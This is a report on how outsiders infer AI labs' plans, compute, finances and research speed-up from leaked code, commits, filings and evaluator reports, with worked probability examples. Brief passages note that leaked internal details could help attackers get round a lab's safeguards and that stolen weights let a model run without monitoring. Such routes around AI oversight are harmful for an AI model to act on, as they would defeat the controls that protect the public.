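Anthropic might have trouble proving that it owns the original Claude Code source. US copyright law does not protect code that an AI system created, as Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) explains, and Claude Code had reportedly written about 90% of its own source. Jenkins leaves open whether the engineers' direction of the tool would count as human authorship. A lab that attributes more of its code to AI may find that code harder to protect after a leak.

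A deletion is only modest evidence that a trace was real, though analysts sometimes treat it as confirmation. OpenAI had good reason to correct "GPT-5.4" whether it was the name of a finished model or an engineer's guess, since either would have started rumours.

### Hints on purpose

Labs also benefit from some disclosures. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a photograph of strawberries while the press was reporting on a secret reasoning project called Strawberry. OpenAI released the model as o1 the next month. The photograph was free publicity for a product people could not yet use. Anonymous releases can have a similar effect. According to tbreak, hiding Ox Alpha's maker increased interest in the model.

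This makes people suspicious of real accidents. Some suspected that OpenAI had leaked gpt-oss deliberately, and others wondered the same about Claude Code. Kim (2026) answered "Probably not" about the latter in *The Claude Code Source Leak*. That seems right, because a lab that wanted attention could have leaked a single name, whereas this leak exposed Anthropic's plans and code to competitors, and Anthropic then worked to have the copies removed.

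Removing traces and planting them damage the evidence in different ways. The table shows the effect of each on the invented example from the beginning of the report, where the chance of a release is 20% and a name appears before 60% of releases and in 10% of months without one.

| What the lab does | Chance of release if a name appears | Chance of release if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10% |
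| Removes three-quarters of all names | 60% | 18% |
| Removes three-quarters of names only when a release is near | 27% | 19% |
| Plants names, so that they appear in 30% of months with no release | 33% | 13% |

If the lab removes names indiscriminately, sightings are rarer but just as informative as before. Outsiders learn almost nothing from the absence of a name, since the chance of a release stays close to 20%. If the lab hides the names of real products more carefully than those of experiments, sightings themselves become less informative, because most of the names that still get out are false alarms. Planting names has a similar effect.

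Analysts cause part of this problem themselves. When a news site reports that it found a model's name in a particular file, it also tells the lab which file to clean up. A rate measured before the report may no longer apply afterwards.

### The case for secrecy

Security is a better reason for labs to keep secrets than a wish to surprise customers. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security who reviewed the Claude Code leak for Nolan, worried that it revealed how Anthropic's internal systems work. Skilled attackers could use such details to look for ways around the company's safeguards. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours, other criminals had exploited the publicity by setting up fake repositories that offered the "leaked" code but contained password-stealing malware.

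Theft of the models themselves would be worse. A thief with a model's weights can run it without the lab's monitoring or restrictions, and the weights can be as small as a large video game (gpt-oss-120b fits into 65 GB). A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, which gives labs one reason to hide full reasoning and detailed scores. As a commenter on Hacker News put it, "You can't un-leak a roadmap", whereas engineers can rewrite exposed code in a week.

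These arguments are strongest for weights, security systems and unreleased designs, and much weaker for summary figures such as the share of a lab's code that AI writes. Anthropic has published that figure several times, and it seems unlikely to help anyone break into the company or copy Claude.

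## How inferences go wrong and how to test them

Labs distort open traces when they delete names or export code in batches, but people reading the traces also make many mistakes of their own. The same few errors occur whether the evidence is a commit, a config file or a job advert. One of the hardest to notice is counting a single source several times.

### ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) described a small code-writing model from Microsoft and compared it with larger ones, listing ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters. The number was news because OpenAI had never disclosed ChatGPT's size, and its earlier GPT-3 had 175 billion. It was easy to believe that Microsoft's staff would know, since Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and ran its models.

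The researchers withdrew the paper four days after posting it. They explained in a note that they had no direct knowledge of the figure and had "relied solely on" an article, which the paper had not cited. The article was a Forbes piece from February 2023, published before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Circular sourcing means that several reports look independent but rest on one original claim. Here, a Microsoft paper took a number from a sentence in Forbes, and readers could then quote it as Microsoft's. Anyone who cited both Forbes and the paper was counting the same claim twice.

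In April 2026, long after the withdrawal, Hugging Face's page for *CodeFusion* still had a comment saying that, according to the paper, "gpt3.5 has 20B parameters". In their note, the researchers had raised no problem with the code model itself, and *CodeFusion* later appeared at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. A reader who finds the paper there has no obvious reason to look up why an earlier version was withdrawn.

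Losing its source doesn't make the figure wrong, and there is some separate evidence about it. In 2024 Matthew Finlayson's team estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096 from the scores that OpenAI's API returned. In a conventional model without separate experts, each layer has about 12 times the square of the hidden size in parameters:

12 × 4,096² = 201 million

At that rate, a model with 20 billion parameters would need about 99 layers. GPT-3 had 96, but its hidden size was three times as large. Meta's Llama 2 7B has the same hidden size as the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 32 layers. So GPT-3.5 Turbo probably either had far fewer than 20 billion parameters or was a mixture of experts, whose total parameter count can't be estimated from its hidden size.

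### The Mythos slide

A similar rumour from 2026 attributes a figure for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to a slide at Build, Microsoft's developer conference.

Anyone can check what Microsoft AI said in its 2 June keynote against the official transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). The speaker described a trillion-fold growth in training compute over 15 years and predicted another thousandfold in the next few. The talk introduced seven Microsoft models but did not mention Mythos or give a FLOP figure for any model. In an April essay, *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, the division's head, Suleyman, had given only a round number of over 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models of 2025.

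The transcript doesn't refute the rumour, since it covers one talk and none of the slides. But the attribution is unverified until somebody produces a recording that shows the slide.

Even if the slide is genuine, it is unclear how Microsoft got the information. Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power were Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so Microsoft had no obvious way to measure the training run. The slide's creator might have copied an outsider's estimate, in which case the slide would not be independent evidence for that estimate.

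One tentative estimate in circulation puts the training compute of Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running all of them for 90 days at 30% utilisation would provide 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have needed about half of the company's chips for three months, or fewer for longer. The compute estimate is therefore possible, but an estimate five times smaller would also pass this check.

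### What a second report is worth

The opening section's invented example shows how much circular sourcing matters. There, seeing a model's name raised the chance of a release from 20% to 60%. Now suppose that a second sign turns up, independent of the first and equally strong, which means that it too appears before 60% of releases and in 10% of the months without one:

P(release | both signs) = (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.072 / 0.080 = 0.9

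The chance that a release is near rises from 60% to 90%. If the second sign is only another website showing the same screenshot, it would have appeared whether or not a release was near, so the chance stays at 60%.

Often one can't tell which it is. Let c be the chance that the second report is a copy. The first sign left the odds of a release at 1.5 to one, and the second report multiplies them by:

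(c + 0.6(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Chance of a release |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 100% | 60% |

If there is a 50% chance that the second site copied the first, it loses most of its value as evidence. Spending an hour finding out where the second site got its information is therefore usually more useful than finding a third site.

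Two sources are easy to recognize as dependent when one credits the other. Epoch AI credits The Information, a technology news outlet, for the figures in its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, so an article that cites both has only one source for those figures. Two traces can also share an origin without either copying the other. If Anthropic told two partners to expect "Fable 5.5" and then changed the number, both would list the wrong name, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

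### Selected evidence

Public repositories are not a random sample of a lab's work. OpenAI publishes Codex because programmers install it on their own machines, and it has no similar reason to publish the code that trains its models.

Missing data can also distort a count that looks complete. Epoch AI's count of very large models includes only announced models whose training compute it can estimate. The first model it counted above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gave around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the count falls short of that, labs may have trained fewer of these models or disclosed less about them. Less disclosure would be the likelier reason, because many of the leading closed models of 2026 had no compute estimate as of August.

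Selection also affects predictions, because people repeat the ones that came true. Suppose 30 people each post a different day in June as their prediction for a launch, and the launch happens in June. One of them must be right and will probably post the prediction again, while the other 29 say nothing.

Professionals have the same incentive. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, an article for paying subscribers of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) wrote that the Wall Street Journal had recently "confirmed the accuracy" of their team's financial model. That may be true, but one confirmed estimate is weak evidence of skill unless readers can also see the estimates that were wrong.

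### Changed signatures and forged screenshots

Counts of AI signatures are easy to misread when a tool's default settings change. If a tool writes 6% of commits and signs three-quarters of them, its measured share is 4.5%. If a new version signs only half, the measured share falls to 3% with no change in use. If Anthropic had turned on undercover mode for all its staff in a single week, a chart of their signed public commits would have looked as if they had stopped using the company's own product.

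An analyst can often tell the two explanations apart by timing. A new default takes effect as people install the new version, usually within days, whereas habits tend to change more slowly. If only the signing has changed, a measure that doesn't depend on signatures, such as package downloads, should stay level.

Forgery is rarer than these honest mistakes but very easy. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and screenshot the result. The person making a Git commit sets its author name, email address and date, and Git doesn't check them. Willison openly used invented dates for the versions of Anthropic's system prompts. A commit's 40-character ID shows that nobody has altered it since, but not that its author line was true. A cryptographic signature, which GitHub marks as "Verified", is much harder to fake.

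GitHub can also make a stranger's commit look like part of the original project. It stores a project and its forks together, so a commit pushed to a fork can open under the original project's web address. GitHub adds a notice that the commit belongs to no branch of that repository, but a forger can crop the notice out of a screenshot. Repository names are just as easy to fake, so the OpenAI staff listed on the accounts in the gpt-oss leak were stronger evidence than the repository names.

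### Six tests for one sighting

Most of these errors are easier to prevent than to correct. The table shows how an analyst could have applied six tests to the Azure catalogue entry for Fable 5.5 in October 2026. The probability in the table is invented.

| Test | Record for the Fable 5.5 entry |
|---|---|
| Archive the evidence | A copy of the page at a public web archive, with the time, as well as a screenshot |
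| State the linking assumption | Microsoft lists a model as available only after Anthropic has settled its name and launch |
| Write the prediction with a date | "Anthropic will sell a model named Fable 5.5 by 30 November": 60% |
| Name a rival explanation | Somebody at Microsoft filled in a test entry with a guessed number |
| Seek a trace of a different kind | The same identifier in Anthropic's own software |
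| Score afterwards | Wrong: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

Analysts should archive a trace first, because labs can delete it within the hour. For code, they should save a link to the exact commit, since a link to a file shows its current version. A copy in an independent archive is better than the analyst's own, which other people have to take on trust.

A linking assumption is most useful when it defines what the estimate covers. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) specifies that its estimates include the computing power a lab uses, whoever owns it, and exclude what a parent company rents to others. One choice about what to count can shift the totals by 10% to 25%, so two careful analysts could disagree by that much without either making a mistake.

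A rival explanation should suggest evidence to look for. In the Solar Open dispute, the similarity between the models' weights was attributed to copying, and the rival explanation was that such weights look alike in all models. Comparing them with the weights of one unrelated model would have tested this.

A trace of a different kind helps because it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. Besides estimating OpenAI's chips from electrical capacity, Epoch AI found that press reports of the company's spending, $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, led to a broadly similar number. One can check this roughly. If the total grew steadily from about 400,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million over the year, the average was 1.05 million, and over the 8,760 hours in a year:

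$16 billion / (1.05 million × 8,760) = $1.74 per chip-hour

That is a believable price, within the $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu assumed. If it had come out at 20 cents or $15, at least one of the inputs would have been badly wrong.

For scoring, the Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. These are the average scores of three imaginary analysts over the 100 months of the opening example:

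| Analyst | Forecast when a name appears | Forecast when none appears | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Uses Bayes' rule | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Treats a name as proof | 100% | 0% | 0.16 |

Reading the code improves an analyst's score by a quarter, but an analyst who treats every name in the code as proof scores no better than one who never read it.

### Outside estimates against Anthropic's accounts

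Labs seldom publish enough for anyone to check estimates of their finances. Anthropic did on 26 October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures for January to June.

| Quantity | Outside figure | Filed figure | Error |
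|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as pieced together in June | $15.7 billion | $16.286 billion | −3.6% |
| Revenue, as known just before the filing | Over $16.23 billion | $16.286 billion | Under 1% |
| Compute spending, as reported in May | About $9 billion | $8.945 billion | +0.6% |
| Future compute commitments, from public announcements | Over $180 billion | Up to $567 billion | Too low by a factor of about three |

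The agreement in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter and above $11.5 billion for the second. But *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that parts of Anthropic's finances had already leaked through drafts of the filing. Morningstar's numbers may have come from those drafts, in which case their agreement with the final version would be another instance of circular sourcing.

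The June figures are a fairer test, because the second quarter hadn't finished. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Smalera (2026) tried to reconstruct the sealed draft from the public record, including a reported $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* added a projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter. If Morningstar's first-quarter figure is right, the $4.8 billion figure was 1.5% too high and the projection was 5.7% too low, so the errors partly cancelled. Augment, which published Smalera's reconstruction, warned that the reconstruction's most important numbers came second-hand from material for investors, so their accuracy reflects the quality of the leaks more than anyone's skill at inference.

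Augment listed the gap between Anthropic's "run rate" and its audited revenue among the things outsiders couldn't know. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and passed $50 billion on 1 June, according to The Next Web. Dividing by 12 gives monthly revenue of $0.75 billion, $2.5 billion and $4.17 billion. If revenue grew in a straight line between those dates and kept rising at the same pace in June, then in billions of dollars:

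| Period | Calculation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3 × (0.75 + 2.5) / 2 | 4.88 |
| April and May | 2 × (2.5 + 4.17) / 2 | 6.67 |
| June | (4.17 + 5.0) / 2 | 4.58 |
| Total | | 16.13 |

That is 1% below the filed figure. Assuming steady percentage growth gives $15.6 billion, which is 4% below. Anyone could have done this calculation in June, but it deserves less credit now that the answer is known, because it is tempting to choose whichever curve fits better.

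The compute figure's accuracy was also partly luck. Epoch AI relayed reports that Anthropic's spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. With both numbers rounded to the nearest billion, the sum could have been off by 11% even if the reports were right. The figure went out of date quickly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, so assuming that spending would stay at $6 billion would have given an estimate about 40% too low.

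The filing can also be used to roughly check Epoch AI's chip count. If Anthropic had used 1.19 million H100 equivalents throughout the half-year, its filed expense would come to $1.73 per chip-hour. The true price was presumably lower, because the number of chips was growing and the expense covers other infrastructure. This fits the estimate reasonably well, whereas twice as many chips would imply a price below 90 cents.

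Outsiders were furthest wrong about Anthropic's compute commitments. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which used filings, company statements and similar records but no press reports, counted more than $180 billion of commitments in Anthropic's announcements. The total in the filing was far larger, at up to $567 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. AllMind's number was correct as a minimum, and Anthropic may have signed some of the deals later, but a reader who took it for the total would have missed about two-thirds. Estimates still differed after the filing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, though the two writers may be counting different obligations.

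Smalera's reconstruction has a better example of what public records can reveal. A filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, revealed Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from xAI, at a reported $1.25 billion a month. An analyst who searched only for documents from Anthropic would have missed it.

On 8 July, a week into the third quarter, SemiAnalysis also predicted in a headline that profit for the quarter would be over $1 billion. Mowshowitz relays Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Together they give an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, so the forecast was right by that measure.

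Adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and some charitable gifts. In the first half of the year, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion but lost $693 million with those costs included, a difference of about $1.15 billion a quarter. If the costs were similar in the third quarter, ordinary operating profit was about $0.7 billion, and the headline was wrong by that measure. Specifying the kind of profit in the forecast would have avoided this ambiguity.

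## What forecasters and governments do with the results

Anthropic's accounts eventually showed how accurate outside estimates of its revenue had been. Most estimates about AI labs are never checked this way, but forecasters and governments still use them to decide what to expect and what to regulate.

### From a compute database to a forecast

Forecasters extend past growth in training compute to predict future models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this to estimate how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. In its median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as it was between 2010 and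 2024, and counted how many would exceed the threshold.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Even for a date less than two years away, the highest count was eight times the lowest.

The forecast also depends on which models have compute estimates. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable new models did. Epoch AI argued that the gap mattered little in the long run, because extending both counts to 2030 gives 140 and 155 models a year. That was reasonable as long as the models without estimates resembled the others. By August 2026, the models without estimates included the best models of several leading labs, which are the most likely to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

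If training compute had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest run would have reached 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but no known run was that large. The database can't show whether growth slowed or the labs stopped disclosing their compute.

### From faster engineers to automated research

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research often start from how much AI speeds up that research now. Public code allows only a rough estimate of this. For example, Epoch AI treats its Codex results as an upper limit on the time saved. METR had much better data for its *Independent Assessment*, published in November 2026 after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

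METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

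Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Some progress comes simply from training on more computing power, so the rest, which comes from better methods, has to more than double. If computing power accounts for a third of normal progress, as Redwood Research assumes, methods must improve faster by a factor of:

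(2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5

Cotra's range for the gain is 2.5 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, so labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, which is 2.5² = 6.25 at the low end. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

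If such gains keep compounding, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. But the result depends heavily on the starting number. The table shows the same calculation for several of METR's figures, without the final adjustment for easy ideas running out.

| Speed-up of AI progress | Speed-up of better methods | Speed-up of researchers' labour |
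|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the interval) | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 2.35 | 5.5 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 3.7 | 13.7 |

All four rows also assume that AI caused the whole speed-up, whereas METR guesses that it caused about 80%.

Outsiders would have struggled to make this forecast from released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support an account of steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that account. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

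### From a sighting to a market price

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on events, including the release dates of AI models. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%.

In the opening section's invented example, a contract on a release within 30 days is worth 60 cents once the model's name appears in public code. In the example's second version, where engineers are more careless with names, the same contract is worth only 33 cents. A trader who pays 60 cents, assuming the first version's rates, would then lose 27 cents on average.

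The calculation also works in reverse. If the price rises from 20 to 45 cents after a sighting, the odds have risen from 0.25 to 0.82, so traders are treating the name as evidence of about 3.3 to one. Anyone who collected such price changes over many sightings, including false alarms, could test whether traders overreact to screenshots.

A trader can also read the code correctly and still lose the bet. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about twenty partners on 26 June. The payout of a contract on "release by 30 June" would have depended on whether its rules counted a limited preview as a release. Markets also give people a financial reason to forge a sighting, and a lab employee who knows the real date can profit at the expense of traders guessing from the code.

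### When the threshold falls inside the margin of error

Unlike traders, who can act on a probability, regulators often need a yes or no. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

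Say that an outsider estimates a model's training compute at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, accurate to within a factor of three. The true figure could then be anywhere between:

6 × 10²⁴ / 3 = 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ × 3 = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The EU's threshold is inside that range, so the estimate can't settle which side the model is on. It can still give a probability. Assume that the range is a 90% interval, as in Epoch AI's database, and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For an estimate E, accurate to within a factor of k, the chance that the true figure exceeds a threshold T is:

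P = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(T/E) / ln k)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Accurate to within a factor of | Chance of being above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 (assumed) | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 31 | 82% |

V4-Pro is the most interesting case because DeepSeek published almost everything needed for the estimate, which covers only the basic arithmetic of pre-training. Adding 4% for attention or later training would put the model over the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so it is probably above it despite the 48%. This matters because the EU exempts open-weight models from some paperwork only if they don't pose systemic risk.

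The law and the database also count compute differently. Epoch AI explains that the EU's total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, while the Biden administration's now-revoked executive order on AI excluded it. Epoch AI's own estimates also exclude it. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

A more basic objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. In one DeepSeek experiment, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training. But before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger.

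### How Congress used evidence about DeepSeek

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's ruling Communist Party, published a report on DeepSeek. The committee called the company a serious threat to national security (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025) and demanded answers from Nvidia about its chips.

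Much of the report's evidence was public. The committee used DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security firm's analysis of code on DeepSeek's login page to show where users' data went. Company records helped it trace DeepSeek's ownership, and Nvidia's accounts showed how much it sold through Singapore. But the committee relied on private statements from US companies, including OpenAI, for the accusation that DeepSeek had trained its models on American models' answers. Readers can't check those statements, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

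The section on chips shows how much the linking assumption matters. The committee cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could DeepSeek have obtained it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes: Nvidia designed it for China under the rules of the time |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, for the same reason |
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, if bought before the October 2022 controls |
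| H100 | 10,000 | Harder to explain |

The committee accurately described these chips as "currently restricted", but a reader could easily take that to mean that DeepSeek had broken the rules to get all 60,000. The estimate raises that suspicion mainly about the H100s.

Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's revenue but under 2% of its deliveries, which the committee took as a sign of possible smuggling. But companies also use Singapore offices to pay for chips that go to data centres elsewhere, so the gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. Singapore's prosecution of three people over suspected chip exports is stronger evidence that some smuggling took place.

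In a follow-up letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, drew on documents obtained from Nvidia (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The documents showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, which outsiders could hardly have learned from public records. The letter also quotes an Nvidia document that puts V3's training at 2.788 million H800 hours, but the quoted sentence matches one in DeepSeek's public paper word for word, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

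Moolenaar wrote in his letter that there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor when Nvidia worked with it. Researchers later found procurement records showing that Chinese military bodies were using its models. Anyone can download those models, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek works for the military. Moolenaar nevertheless urged strict enforcement of the rule against military use of Nvidia's H200 chips, even if that stopped their sale to China altogether.

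Others used the same 2.788 million hours to argue nearly the opposite, that export controls had failed and China didn't need large numbers of American chips. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds some merit in the claim about export controls but rejects the one about chips. The hours used for one training run don't show how many chips a whole company or country needs.

### Checking a treaty from outside

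Countries that agreed to limit AI training would also want to know whether the others were complying. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort the possible checks by how much cooperation they require. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records require little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Inspections need its permission, and other methods depend on special rules for AI chips or special features in them.

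A rough calculation shows what the checks that need no cooperation could find. An H100 running for 90 days at 30% utilisation does about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, so a banned run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 43,000 H100s for that long. They would draw about 60 megawatts, at 1,376 watts each including cooling and other overheads.

A new site of that size is hard to hide from satellites, but it looks the same whether it is used to train a banned model or answer customers' questions. Spreading the training run over a year would cut the power needed to about 15 megawatts, and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cut it by another factor of ten. Open traces could give inspectors good reasons to ask for access to a site, but someone would still have to go inside to find out what it is being used for.

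### Legal reports and evaluators inside the labs

Governments can legally require companies to give them information that outsiders would otherwise have to estimate. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including their training compute, but the public gets only a summary of the training data. California's largest developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

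These rules still depend on companies reporting honestly, and outside estimates can help catch those that don't. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the authorities to a model that seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk. A public compute estimate well above 10²⁵ FLOP would be an obvious reason to do so.

Labs have also started to give independent evaluators inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-like access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

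OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four groups, including METR. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This gives evaluators more freedom than METR had when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who controls publication |
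|---|---|---|---|
| Open traces | Facts a lab would rather not announce, across many labs | Most private work | The analyst |
| Legal reports | Incidents, training compute, risks from internal use | Whatever the law doesn't cover | The company and the authorities, who keep much of it confidential |
| Inside evaluators | Unreleased models, internal data, staff's opinions | Labs that don't let them in | The evaluator, subject to the lab's redactions |

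Anthropic's public and private statements about its own speed-up show what inside access adds. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its main estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

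The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, so even evaluators with internal data could not establish whether it had been crossed, the same problem outsiders have when they estimate FLOP.

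Readers can't check METR's reasoning in full either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't repeat its analysis the way they can recount the commits in the Codex repository.

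Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published findings less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public wording. Those findings are some evidence of independence, and METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because a lab can end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a legal right of access would be harder to withdraw.

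### What the practice costs

Labs' most common objection to publishing these findings is that it helps competitors. The concern is real for details that take skill to extract, which is why Carlini's team didn't publish the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is less convincing for names and settings in public code. Rival engineers can read those themselves, so an article about them mainly helps people who can't.

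Individual employees have less protection than their companies. Navigara's *OpenAI — Engineering Performance* (2026) publishes scores for individual accounts, including one based on 443 commits. An engineer who moves to a private project will appear to have stopped working, and a recruiter or manager may not realise why. The average score in one OpenAI repository fell by 56.5% over 90 days, which could mean that people were working elsewhere. Epoch AI avoided most of this risk in its Codex study by reporting results for 41 contributors as a group. There is seldom a good reason to report results for individuals instead.

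False accusations can do lasting harm even when the accuser apologises quickly, as Ko did after two days in the Solar Open dispute. Upstage could answer with a full training record, but a company that hadn't kept one, or couldn't safely publish it, would have found it much harder to clear its name. Mistakes are worse when a government acts on them, because a company could lose access to chips or contracts. An estimate good enough for a forecast may justify asking a company for documents, but it does not justify punishing the company.

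Labs that publish receive the most scrutiny, which is the most awkward drawback of this work. DeepSeek disclosed its chip-hours, and commentators and Congress then used the figure against American policy or against DeepSeek itself. Critics had no such figure for labs that disclosed nothing. If openness mainly brings trouble, labs will publish less, and researchers and regulators will have less evidence.

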